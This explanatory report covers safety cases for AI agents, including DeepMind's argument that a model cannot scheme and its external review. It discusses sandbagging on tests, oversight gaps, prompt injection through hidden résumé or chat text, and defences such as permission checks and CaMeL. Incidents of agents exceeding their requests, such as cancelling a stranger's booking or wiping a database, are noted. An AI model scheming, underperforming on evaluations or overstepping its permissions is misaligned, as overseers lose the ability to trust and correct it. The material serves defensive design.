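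The margin can disappear within a few model generations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set of cyber tests, but none of the 13 challenges in a newer set from start to finish. A claim of inability therefore now depends on the newer set. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had crossed an early-warning threshold but had not reached the critical level. It kept its mitigations in place as a precaution, so it was no longer relying on inability alone.

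### DeepMind's case about scheming

In 2025 DeepMind published an inability case about scheming for an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scheming is when an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if it had such goals. DeepMind therefore did not have to prove what the model's goals are, which would be much harder.

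The argument has two premises. The first is that, to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use that knowledge. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. DeepMind supported the first premise by considering how a model might sabotage code, research or decisions, and the second with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

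DeepMind's argument holds if the model lacks either ability, so it fails only if the model has both. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the tests missed real stealth and a 20% chance that they missed real situational awareness (both numbers are invented). If the errors are independent, the chance that the model has both abilities is only 4%. But, as with safeguards that fail together, the errors may share a cause. A model that deliberately did badly on all the tests would produce both errors at once, and the chance could then be as high as 20%.

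### What the outside reviewers found

Clymer and colleagues recommended that independent experts write a "risk case" to set against each safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar exercise. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total. They first read DeepMind's case separately to avoid groupthink, then looked for defeaters claim by claim, worked out for themselves how severe harm could occur, and wrote three counter-arguments.

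The reviewers called the inability claim clear, the argument well presented and the tests thoughtful, and they commended DeepMind for making the tests public. Compared with most public justifications for releasing an advanced model, DeepMind's was unusually open about its structure, its dependence on test results and some of its possible defeaters. The review was possible only because DeepMind had published the case.

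Their most basic criticism was that DeepMind had not described the system it was calling safe. "AI model" could mean the language model alone, or the model with its scaffolding, memory, tools and guardrails. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" covered only DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Search.

To fill the gap, the reviewers drew up their own description with eleven components, including the people who assign and review the work, the software that assembles the model's instructions, its memory, its tools and the monitors. DeepMind's tests mainly covered one component, the language model itself. The others could make up for abilities the model lacks. For example, a model that is poor at discovering its circumstances might find them described in its instructions or in notes from earlier sessions. A model might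 also need little stealth if it could reach its goal through steps that each look harmless.

The type of argument was also somewhat unclear. DeepMind called it an inability argument, but required such a high level of stealth on the grounds that human oversight would catch anything less. That makes it partly a control argument, which has to describe the controls. The reviewers could not find out who checked the model's work, how quickly anyone could intervene, or who had the authority to shut it down.

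DeepMind argued that this oversight was strong by comparing the model with employees. It claimed that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases the ordinary checks failed, and people with access to a powerful system caused severe harm without needing to hide anything.

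The CrowdStrike example is the stronger of the two. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 or more deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the $1 billion threshold. Both events were accidents, so they don't prove that a model could cause such damage on purpose without much skill at concealment. But they undermine the claim that ordinary oversight is enough to prevent severe harm, for which DeepMind had offered little evidence beyond a short comparison with human employees. They also suggest that keeping a model away from systems such as a global update service would reduce this risk more directly than testing its stealth.

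The test results supported a narrower conclusion than DeepMind's. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests required the model to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They thought two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful support. They concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities the tests measured, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use.

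The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, and they applied the standards for a real deployment decision. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make such a decision or had published it as research. They attributed the gaps to the current state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular. The missing system description is a serious problem even by research standards, because readers cannot tell which system the conclusion covers.

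### How long the case stays valid

DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers objected that this limit was informal and had no measurable conditions. They wanted DeepMind to state which changes to the model, its tools or its use would invalidate the case. Such conditions are especially important when the case argues that a model is unable to scheme, because developers are working to create some of the abilities that the model must lack for the argument to hold. Situational awareness, planning and an understanding of what people are thinking all make an agent more useful.

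Later results are mixed. In November 2025 DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, and judged that it had not reached the level of concern. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on the next release, notes that Google reported further gains on its tests for AI research and misalignment but considered the model too inconsistent to qualify. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found notably more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5, with misbehaviour in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios. This is evidence about disposition and does not refute a claim of inability, but it makes that claim more important because there is less reason to rely on the model's good behaviour if the claim is wrong.

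DeepMind played a small part in the review. It clarified the main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers came to understand that DeepMind had worded the claim broadly on purpose, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. This assumption makes the missing description of that oversight more important.

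Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated ten days before the review's date, addresses some of the criticism. It makes stealth and situational awareness a "tracked capability level", a level at which a model may pose significant risk. DeepMind treats a model below all its levels as acceptable for further development and deployment, on the grounds that the model should lack the necessary capabilities. This rule uses an inability argument to justify lighter treatment. A model that reaches the tracked level needs a further risk assessment before external or high-risk internal use. DeepMind requires a supplementary safety case only at the higher, "critical" levels.

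The framework is also more specific about when a conclusion expires. DeepMind reassesses a later version before external release if its capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier justification. When testing, it tries to allow for the scaffolding that people are likely to add. But this reassessment depends on there being a new version of the model, and the reviewers' examples show that an old version with new access can be just as dangerous.

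### Can a customer reuse the developer's case?

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to reuse DeepMind's safety case for a hypothetical customer. RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people, wanted a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5, with a very low risk of injury and less than $10 million in damage from faulty code. DeepMind's claim did not address losses of that size because it concerned only severe harm. It also covered only use inside Google, where DeepMind could make assumptions about oversight that might not hold at RobotCorp.

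The team could not make a convincing case for the original plan, so it limited the agent to RobotCorp's product developers and added controls to how the company checks and releases software. It also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in better controls and more evidence. The company was fictional, and the team had no real evidence that the new controls would work, but the exercise illustrates how a customer can replace a weak argument about the model with a more promising one about its own system.

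### A safety case for the sorter

The sorter's employer is also a customer. Its general-purpose model can write software, so an inability argument is unavailable for most of the alarming harms, and the employer has to rely on control. Its top claim might read as follows:

*For the next twelve months, in its current configuration and for about 3,000 applications, the sorter will not disclose, alter or delete any application, and its filing will meet the employer's written standard of fairness.*

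Four smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Type of argument | Evidence | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sorter can only read applications and move them from the inbox into one of five folders. | Control | A list of tools and permissions taken from the running system; failed attempts to delete, edit and send | Someone left a second credential in the system. |
| No application can leave the employer's network through the sorter. | Control | Failed attempts to connect to outside computers from where the sorter runs | The supplier hosts the model, so every application leaves the network. |
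| The sorter's filing meets the fairness standard. | Trustworthiness | Tests with matched applications on this exact configuration; the recruiter's checks of rejected applications | Real applications differ from the test ones, or contain hidden instructions. |
| Nobody changes the model, tools, credentials or network rules without repeating the checks. | Assumption about use | A change log and a named person responsible for it | The supplier updates the model without notice. |

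The claim about fairness is the weakest because the sorter's limits don't support it. It depends on how the model will treat applications nobody has seen yet, and the evidence comes from a sample. The claims about tools and the network could also be wrong, but a technician can test them directly.

If the control claims hold, the employer no longer needs to approve each filing to guard against leaks, and it has little reason to test the model's hacking skills. It still has to check rejections. Suppose the sorter rejects 2,000 applicants a year and the recruiter reads a random 200 of those applications. At three minutes each, this takes her 10 hours, compared with 150 hours to read every application the employer receives. If she finds ten that belonged in another folder, the employer should expect about 100 such mistakes among the 2,000, and the top claim fails if the written standard allows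 fewer.

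## How aviation, car safety, biology and medicine trade limits for lighter checks

Aircraft makers, carmakers, biology laboratories and medical device companies already drop checks because of built-in limits, as the sorter's employer would. They do so under written rules. The rules give different amounts of relief, but all set out what the limit is, how to prove that it holds and what ends the relief.

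### Aviation: separate programs on one computer

Aircraft makers use the DO-178C standard to show that the software on board is safe enough to fly. They give each program a level according to the worst effect its failure could have, and the level determines how many objectives the developers must meet. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* gives the numbers:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
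|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

In an independent check, someone other than the developer verifies the work. Level A corresponds to a failure rate of at most one in a billion per flight hour. Confirming that rate from flight experience would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, so the standard instead regulates how developers write and check the software.

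Suppose one computer runs both the Level A flight-control software and a program that records cabin temperatures for the maintenance crew. By itself, the recorder would be Level D. But a bug in it could cause a catastrophe by overwriting the flight controls' memory or taking up all the processor's time. Unless the two programs are separated, the recorder's developers would have to work to Level A as well.

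Partitioning provides the separation by giving each program its own memory and share of processor time, which other programs can't use. A fault in the recorder can then, at worst, lose some temperature readings, so the recorder has to meet 26 objectives instead of 71.

To earn this relief, the aircraft maker has to show that the recorder cannot affect the flight controls through anything they share. The software that enforces the partition needs at least as much assurance as the most critical program it protects, because if the partition failed, a Level D bug could cause a Level A failure. The relief no longer applies if the separation is lost, for example if an engineer later lets the recorder write to memory that the flight controls read.

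This trade is worthwhile because a partition can be small, so developers can focus their careful work on one small piece of software instead of several large ones. In the sorter, the equivalent piece is the code that checks each filing request, which is far smaller and easier to inspect than a language model.

Unlike a safety case, DO-178C gives developers a list of objectives and mostly leaves unstated why meeting them is enough. A NASA project called Explicate '78 reconstructed the missing argument as an assurance case, which is much the same as a safety case, in a report on the website of the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Aviation could rely on a list because it had long experience of which practices produce safe software. Companies that deploy AI agents don't have that experience yet, so they have to write out the argument.

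### Cars: one strict requirement becomes two easier ones

The ISO 26262 standard covers electrical and electronic systems in cars. Engineers give each safety requirement an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. The QM ("quality management") rating is below A and requires only ordinary quality control.

A carmaker can lower a level through decomposition. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes this as breaking one safety requirement into redundant ones that can each achieve the safety goal independently. (In a safety case, all the parts of a decomposed claim must be true. Here, either part is enough.)

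The standard allows only certain splits. According to a table from No Magic, a maker of engineering software, ASIL D can be split into C and A, B and B, or D and QM. ASIL C can be split into B and A, or C and QM. If QM counts as 0 and the levels A to D count as 1 to 4, each split adds up to the original level, so the carmaker can divide the burden in different ways but can't reduce the total.

Take a steering lock that must never engage while the car is moving, and suppose this requirement is ASIL D. The carmaker could replace it with two requirements:

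- The lock's controller sends the command to lock only when it measures a speed of zero.
- A separate switch supplies power to the lock's motor only when it measures a speed of zero.

Each requirement is now rated ASIL B(D), where the letter in brackets is the original level. The lock can engage at speed only if the controller and the switch both fail.

The carmaker has to prove that the two parts won't fail together. exida, a functional safety company, distinguishes two ways this can happen. In a cascading failure, a fault in one part makes the other fail, such as when a short circuit in the controller holds the power switch on. In a common-cause failure, one event defeats both, such as when both parts rely on the same speed sensor and it sticks at zero.

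"Freedom from interference" means that no cascading failure between the parts leads to a violation of a safety goal. Independence is stricter, because it also rules out common-cause failures that would do so. A controller and a switch with separate circuits but a shared speed sensor could be free from interference without being independent. Decomposition requires independence, so the shared sensor would return both requirements to ASIL D. A constraint and a monitor must also be independent, as the example of the sorter's shared administrator account showed.

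FS Micro's *Article #56*, a specialist blog post, explains that even a valid decomposition lowers the ASIL for systematic failures, such as design mistakes, but leaves the targets for random hardware failures at the original level.

The split into D and QM is probably the most useful one for AI. One part must meet the entire requirement at full strictness, and the other can be an ordinary component. A company could treat the language model as the ordinary component and a permission check in the application's code as the strict one. The model would then need no special assurance that it won't delete records, as long as it cannot disable or alter the check.

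ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, not how well a system does its normal job (ISO, 2011). The sorter can file an application unfairly without any component malfunctioning, so a carmaker's method for splitting requirements does not justify a lighter fairness test.

### Biology: weakened organisms and lighter containment

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) publishes guidelines for research with recombinant and synthetic DNA. Laboratories can contain an experiment physically, with safety cabinets, sealed rooms and strict procedures, at biosafety levels from BL1 to BL4. They can also contain it biologically, by using an organism that does not survive or spread well outside the laboratory. The 2002 edition of NIH's *Appendix G* allows laboratories built for BL3 or BL4 to choose alternative containment equipment based on how much biological containment the organism provides.

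The lighter checks apply to a host-vector system, which consists of a host, such as a bacterium, and a vector, the piece of DNA that carries new genes into it. According to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026), cloning DNA in systems based on baker's yeast, the bacterium *B. subtilis* or the laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12 is exempt from the guidelines. The exemption doesn't apply to DNA from Risk Groups 3 and 4, which contain the most dangerous organisms, so a harmless host alone doesn't qualify an experiment.

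The proof is that the organism lacks certain features. Under the NIH (2019) guidelines, a strain of *E. coli* belongs to the lowest risk group if its outer coat lacks a component called the O antigen and it carries no active toxins or other virulence factors, nothing that helps it colonise a body, and no genes for any of these. Being absent from the lists of dangerous organisms is not enough to make an organism low-risk, so the laboratory still has to assess it.

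For some systems, laboratories also test whether the limit has failed. Researchers use disabled lentiviruses, a group of viruses that includes HIV, to carry genes into cells. The disabled parts could recombine into a virus that can replicate. NIH's *Lenti Containment Guidance* includes this risk among its criteria for choosing containment, along with the nature of the inserted gene, the amount of virus and a negative test for replicating virus. BL2 or enhanced BL2 is often appropriate for advanced systems with multiple safety features.

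NIH's *Appendix I*, also from the 2002 edition, describes how a laboratory can lose the relief. NIH certifies particular host-vector systems, and a certificate does not cover a modified host or vector. If NIH withdraws a certificate, researchers have to move their DNA into a different system or work at a higher level of physical containment, unless NIH finds the existing clones safe enough.

This arrangement specifies in advance which check returns if the limit fails. The sorter's employer could likewise state in its safety case that if anyone finds an open network route, the sorter stops until a technician closes the route, and the recruiter approves every filing for the following month.

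### Medicine: changes agreed in advance

Medical regulators face a different problem with AI, because the product keeps changing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and generally requires a new submission for significant changes. This process suits a hip implant better than software that improves with new data. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995. In 2022 Congress created the predetermined change control plan, which lets makers update these devices without filing each time.

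For medical devices, the limit is on how the device may change. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan with three parts, and the FDA's 2025 version keeps all three. Suppose a company that sells software for finding fractures in X-ray images wants to add support for two new scanners.

- The **description of modifications** states that the company will retrain the software on images from those two scanners.
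- The **modification protocol** sets the tests and the pass mark. The test images must be independent of the training images and should generally come from different hospitals.
- The **impact assessment** covers benefits and risks, such as the risk that the software gets worse at reading images from older scanners.

The FDA reviews the plan, including each planned modification, together with the device. The company can later release retrained software without a new submission, but only if the software passes the agreed tests.

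The FDA therefore checks the method once, and the company applies it afterwards. The company could run the tests carelessly or distort the results, so the penalty for departing from the plan is severe. Doing so generally makes the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can respond with a seizure or a court injunction. The U.S. Code also provides for notification if a device doesn't function as intended under its plan.

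Another rule guards against gradual drift. Most AI devices reach the market because they are "substantially equivalent" to an older device. If the older device has a change control plan, the FDA compares the new device with the older one as it was before any changes under that plan. Otherwise a company could make several changes that the FDA never examined individually, and a competitor could use the changed device as the baseline for its own.

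The precedent does not cover general-purpose language models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI as of June 2026. A pass mark is much easier to set for software that finds fractures than for an agent that can attempt almost anything. The sorter is closer to the fracture software because it also chooses from a short list of answers. An employer could agree in advance to let the supplier update the model if the new version passes the same fairness test.

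### Driverless cars: permitted conditions

A driverless car's limit is its operational design domain, the conditions in which the manufacturer designed it to drive itself. The domain can specify areas, road types, speeds, weather and times of day. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes an unusually wide domain for California. Within the permitted area, it covers all road types including freeways, all speed limits and all hours, and excludes only widespread snow or ice on the road.

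In return, the manufacturer must prove safety only inside the domain, so Waymo does not need to show that its cars can handle an icy road. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the manufacturer of an ordinary car must test it for at least 50,000 miles throughout the intended domain and describe a safety case. It must also certify that it designed the cars so they cannot drive themselves anywhere else. Adding a road type or a new area, or raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, requires new approval and at least another 25,000 miles of testing.

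The mileage alone is weak evidence, like any short track record. A car that drives 50,000 miles without a crash could still crash once every 17,000 miles on average. Much therefore depends on the safety case and on what the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) does after approval.

On November 11, 2026, the California DMV narrowed Waymo's domain by barring it from the state's freeways. Waymo had started offering driverless freeway rides a year earlier, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action, which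 evidently had not solved the problem. The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates an effective fix.

Waymo pointed out that the incidents near the Highway 101 construction site involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), but it also stopped freeway driving in its other markets (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The DMV acted without waiting for a crash, under rules it had adopted in April. These rules let it remove part of a domain immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, and restore that part once the manufacturer's data show that the problem is resolved.

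The new limit is also easier to enforce than the behaviour that failed. A car needs little more than a map to stay off freeways, whereas staying out of a construction closure requires it to recognise cones, signs and barriers that may have appeared an hour ago. The DMV's new limit hardly depends on the car's judgement, but it also rules out many freeway trips that would have gone well.

### Do these precedents apply to AI agents?

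The limits in these fields mostly have to withstand accidents. A bug in a temperature recorder could get through a gap in the partition, or a speed sensor could stick at zero when the other one has already failed, but neither fault would come from a search for weaknesses. An AI agent may search for a way around a limit while working exactly as its developers intended, because they trained it to try another approach when the first one fails. It can do this without any hostile goal, simply by treating the limit as one more obstacle to finishing its task.

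This difference most weakens arguments that two safeguards are unlikely to fail together. Suppose a random event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past each of two independent barriers. An accident has to get past both at once, which happens once in a million events. But an agent that can keep trying, and that keeps its progress once it is past the first barrier, needs only about 2,000 attempts, 1,000 for each barrier, and it can make that many in an afternoon.

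Biology is a partial exception. Viruses don't plan, but they mutate and recombine in enormous numbers, and natural selection favors any that regain the ability to replicate. Laboratories still get lighter requirements for disabled lentiviruses, but they have to consider the specific way the limit could fail and test for it.

People can also look for ways around the sorter's limits. Zhang and colleagues found that some applicants hide instructions in their résumés, so the sorter faces deliberate attempts even if its own model never makes one.

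Supporters of relief can reply that security engineers have planned for adversaries for decades. They routinely run untrusted software on the assumption that it will attempt every possible attack. Some of the precedents already include such planning. California requires driverless car makers to certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for resisting cyber-attacks and false commands, and to cover cybersecurity in the safety case. According to the Congressional Research Service, makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet must similarly have processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and a plan to find and fix vulnerabilities after the device is on sale.

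The reply works well for limits that don't depend on chance. If the sorter has no credential for deleting records, a determined attempt to delete them fails for the same reason as an accidental one. Aviation's partition is therefore a better model for AI agents than a car's B and B split, which relies on the assumption that two moderately reliable parts won't fail together.

But the device and vehicle rules mainly address outsiders who attack a product, whereas an AI agent would push against its limits from the inside, using access that its operator gave it. Planning for adversaries also limits how much the checks can be lightened. A device maker has to keep looking for vulnerabilities after the sale, because an attacker may find one that the testers missed. The sorter's employer should likewise log and review every request that the permission check refuses.

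## Limits on tools and permissions

The sorter's permission check is one of the limits between the model's text and any change that text causes in the world. Most of these limits don't depend on the model behaving well.

### The path of one tool call

Suppose the sorter has read application 1,482 and the model chooses "second look".

1. **Request.** The model writes a short structured message that names the filing tool, the application and the folder. Nothing has moved yet.
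2. **Policy check.** Ordinary code compares the request with written rules. Is application 1,482 in the inbox? Is "second look" one of the five folders?
3. **Credential.** If the request passes, the software attaches the credential that the applicant database requires.
4. **Execution.** The database checks what the credential permits and moves the application.
5. **Log.** The software records the request, the decision and the result, and it records refusals too.

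Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on how systems authorise tool calls. They treat the model's choice of a tool as a proposal that the surrounding system must approve or refuse. They also want a check at every call instead of one broad permission at the start, a principle security engineers call complete mediation.

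Limits at different steps back each other up. If the sorter has no deletion tool, a request to delete has no effect. If somebody adds the tool by mistake, the policy check can block the request. If the check has a bug, the database still rejects the request, because the credential doesn't cover deletion. The log doesn't block anything, but it lets the employer see attempted deletions.

An instruction such as "never delete an application" is weaker than a policy check because the model receives it as text alongside the résumé and may follow either. The policy check receives only the name of a tool and a few values, so a persuasive paragraph in the résumé cannot sway it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests an enforcement layer by inserting the malicious tool call directly, as if an attacker already controlled the model, so the result depends mainly on the enforcement layer. The protection reduced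 task completion by 8.6 percentage points in interactive use.

A check can only enforce what its rules specify. CoSAI (2026), a coalition that publishes guidance on AI security, describes a consumer agent that was supposed to book a gym class and cancelled a stranger's reservation without being asked. The agent used access it legitimately had. Its permission specified which function of the booking system it could call, but not whose reservation it could change, and the booking system didn't check this either. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise distinguishes a valid credential, which opens a system, from authority for a specific action. A rule for the sorter should therefore specify which applications it may move, from where and to where, not just that it may use the filing tool.

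### Narrowing a permission

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. Each way of applying it leaves a different gap.

An allowlist permits only what is on it. It is safer than a blocklist, which permits anything its author forgot to block. An allowlist can cover tools, the places a tool can reach, or the values it accepts. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, call limits on places and values "tool fencing" and put them in the tool's own code so that they hold regardless of what the model outputs. Limiting the sorter to its five folders is an example of tool fencing.

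Read-only access prevents an AI system from deleting or altering data, but not from disclosing it, and the system can still take in hostile text as it reads. Surapani and colleagues point out that an email inbox needs protection but can also contain instructions from strangers.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. A thief who copies a permanent key has 30 days of access if the employer takes 30 days to notice, but a key that expires after ten minutes is soon useless unless the thief can also request new ones. CoSAI blames a permanent database password for part of the damage in a 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the strictest version, the system issues a credential only after approving a particular request. The agent needs some identity to make that request, so Surapani and colleagues separate the permission to act from a starting identity,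 which proves only which program is asking.

A short-lived credential can still grant broad access. Common permissions such as "send email" don't specify the recipient or the purpose. An agent can also pass its permissions to another agent when it delegates work. An agent asked only to summarise a document should not inherit the delegating agent's permission to edit it.

Limits on amount or rate reduce the damage from a repeated mistake. The employer receives about 12 applications per working day, so it could cap the sorter at 50 filings a day. A fault that would have rejected all 3,000 of a year's applications would then stop after 50 that day. A limit on each action is not enough, because an agent that may refund up to $100 per customer can still pay out $50,000 through 500 refunds. Surapani and colleagues list how to limit the combined effect of permitted actions as one of the main unsolved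 problems in the field.

Finally, irreversible actions can require a person's approval. Safin and Balta suggest "write staging", in which the agent saves a draft and a person makes it final. This works only for a modest number of drafts, because people asked to approve too many stop reading them.

### Which oversight each level of access still needs

Safin and Balta separate two design choices that people often confuse. Agency is what a system can perceive and affect. Autonomy is how much it does without a human. They divide each into five levels. At the lowest level of autonomy, a person commands every sub-task. At the fourth, the agent works alone but waits for approval before consequential actions, and at the fifth, a person only monitors it. For a hiring agent, the five levels of agency and the oversight they leave might look like this:

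| Level of agency | Example | Approval before acting | Other checks still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Text only | Summarises an application that a recruiter pastes in | None | Tests for accuracy and bias |
| 2. Safe local tools | Also flags missing fields | None | The same, and tests of the tools |
| 3. Read-only access | Searches the applicant database | None for permitted records | A rule on who may see which record; a log of reads |
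| 4. Reversible changes | Files applications in folders | None while someone can still correct a filing | Samples of filings, a daily cap and a fairness test |
| 5. Changes that are costly to undo | Sends rejection letters | A person approves each letter or batch | All of the above |

How much an agent can do and how much it does alone are linked choices, because an agent that works alone has nobody to correct its mistakes. Safin and Balta consider read-only agents viable at high autonomy even under strict rules, and powerful agents viable if a person triggers each step. Agents that are both powerful and highly autonomous face the highest barriers. The argument is qualitative, and they say it still needs empirical testing.

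One of their worked examples closely resembles the sorter. A public-sector organisation used an agent to decide which department should handle each incoming document, summarise the document, and email it there. The designers blocked all other changes to the records. They considered having an expert approve every email, but dropped this check as the classifier became more accurate. The system now sends a document to an expert only when the classifier's confidence is low, which catches low-confidence mistakes but not high-confidence ones. Reviewing an occasional sample of high-confidence decisions would add little work.

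Safin and Balta rate these emails as reversible because the recipient can return a misdirected document. Returning it can reverse the delay but not the disclosure. If the document was a medical certificate, the wrong person has already read it. The same action can therefore be at level 4 for one harm and level 5 for another.

The level can also change over time. To prevent damage rather than only measure it, the recruiter has to review the sample of rejected applications before the hiring decision, because a rejection becomes irreversible once somebody else has the job.

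### When harmless tools are dangerous together

A reviewer who approves tools one at a time can miss a danger that only a combination creates. Suppose the sorter, which reads applications, also gets a tool for looking up employers on the web. Fetching a web page sends a request to the page's server, and that request can carry data, so the sorter could now send private information from the applications to an outside server.

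Checking every combination of tools soon becomes impractical as tools are added, since 50 tools form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. It is easier to label each tool with any of a few dangerous properties it has, then check which of those properties the whole set contains.

The software developer Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, proposed three properties that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a stranger's hidden instruction, collect private data and send it to the stranger. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, the agent follows text that it should only read as if it were a command.

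Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties within a session until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The three properties are processing untrusted inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval.

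| Properties | Example | Meta's rule | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input and private data | Scores résumés for a recruiter to read | Permitted | Hidden text raises a score |
| Untrusted input and action | Reads public web pages and posts summaries on a public site | Permitted | Planted text changes a post |
| Private data and action | Pays salaries from the company's own records | Permitted | The model pays the wrong amount |
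| All three | Reads mail from strangers, searches the inbox and sends replies | Supervise | Planted text makes the agent forward private mail |

Meta's diagram labels each pair "safe", but this means safe only from the worst results of prompt injection. AI systems can also cause harm without an attacker, as the coding system did when it wiped a production database.

The two lists give different results for the sorter. It reads untrusted résumés and private data but cannot communicate externally, so it has only two of Willison's properties. It has all three of Meta's, because moving an application counts as a change, so under Meta's rule it needs supervision. Meta's third property covers everything from choosing a folder to transferring money. The rule is therefore useful as a quick test that an agent needs a closer look, but the employer still has to ask how much the agent can change. Checking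 a sample of rejections is reasonable supervision for the sorter, but sampling would not be enough for an agent that sends email, because it would reveal a leak only after the data had been sent.

The limit to one session also matters because, if an agent keeps notes, untrusted text it reads on Monday can influence what it does with private data on Tuesday.

### CaMeL: a design for agents that need all three

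Many useful agents have to read text written by strangers, use private data and take actions. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), is meant to make this combination safe by design. *CaMeLoT*, by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), illustrates the design with a plan for finding Bob's email address in a chat channel and telling him about a meeting.

1. A "privileged" model sees the user's request but none of the chat. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
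2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the chat.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the chat and returns an address. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it. Before it sends the message, a policy written in code inspects the labels and allows or blocks the call.

An instruction hidden in the chat cannot add a step, because the program already exists and the quarantined model, which reads the chat, cannot act. The instruction could still make that model return the wrong address. The labels and policies are meant to catch this second attack.

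CaMeL's main test set is *AgentDojo*, which has 97 ordinary tasks, such as managing email or making bank payments, and 629 attack cases. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks. Later reruns mostly confirm the security, but in many of them CaMeL completed far fewer tasks than this suggests. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival system the paper introduces. *Kairos* (2026) also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands reran the banking tasks. CaMeL blocked every attack and completed 18 of 48 runs with the policies on. It completed about twice as many when they were off, but some attacks got through.

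Part of the apparent security comes from agents that stop early. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 cases in which CaMeL stopped the attack but left the user's task unfinished. In 4,706 of them, the agent had made at most two tool calls. The model in that test often failed to write its plan in the form CaMeL needs, so a different model might do better.

The newest figures are more favourable. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and tested five models with the policies off. On average, CaMeL cut the share of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, it reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

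All of these comparisons involve some conflict of interest. *SecureClaw*, *Kairos* and *MetaPermit* each promote a competing design, and one of Peters-Gill's co-authors helped to create CaMeL. Their settings also differ, so the best estimate of the drop in completion rate is a range, from about 13 percentage points with strong models and no policies to considerably more with strict policies, which roughly halved the number of completed runs in the banking tests. Much of the drop is inherent in CaMeL's design, because it writes its plan before it reads any data and so cannot add a step when a document turns out to require one.

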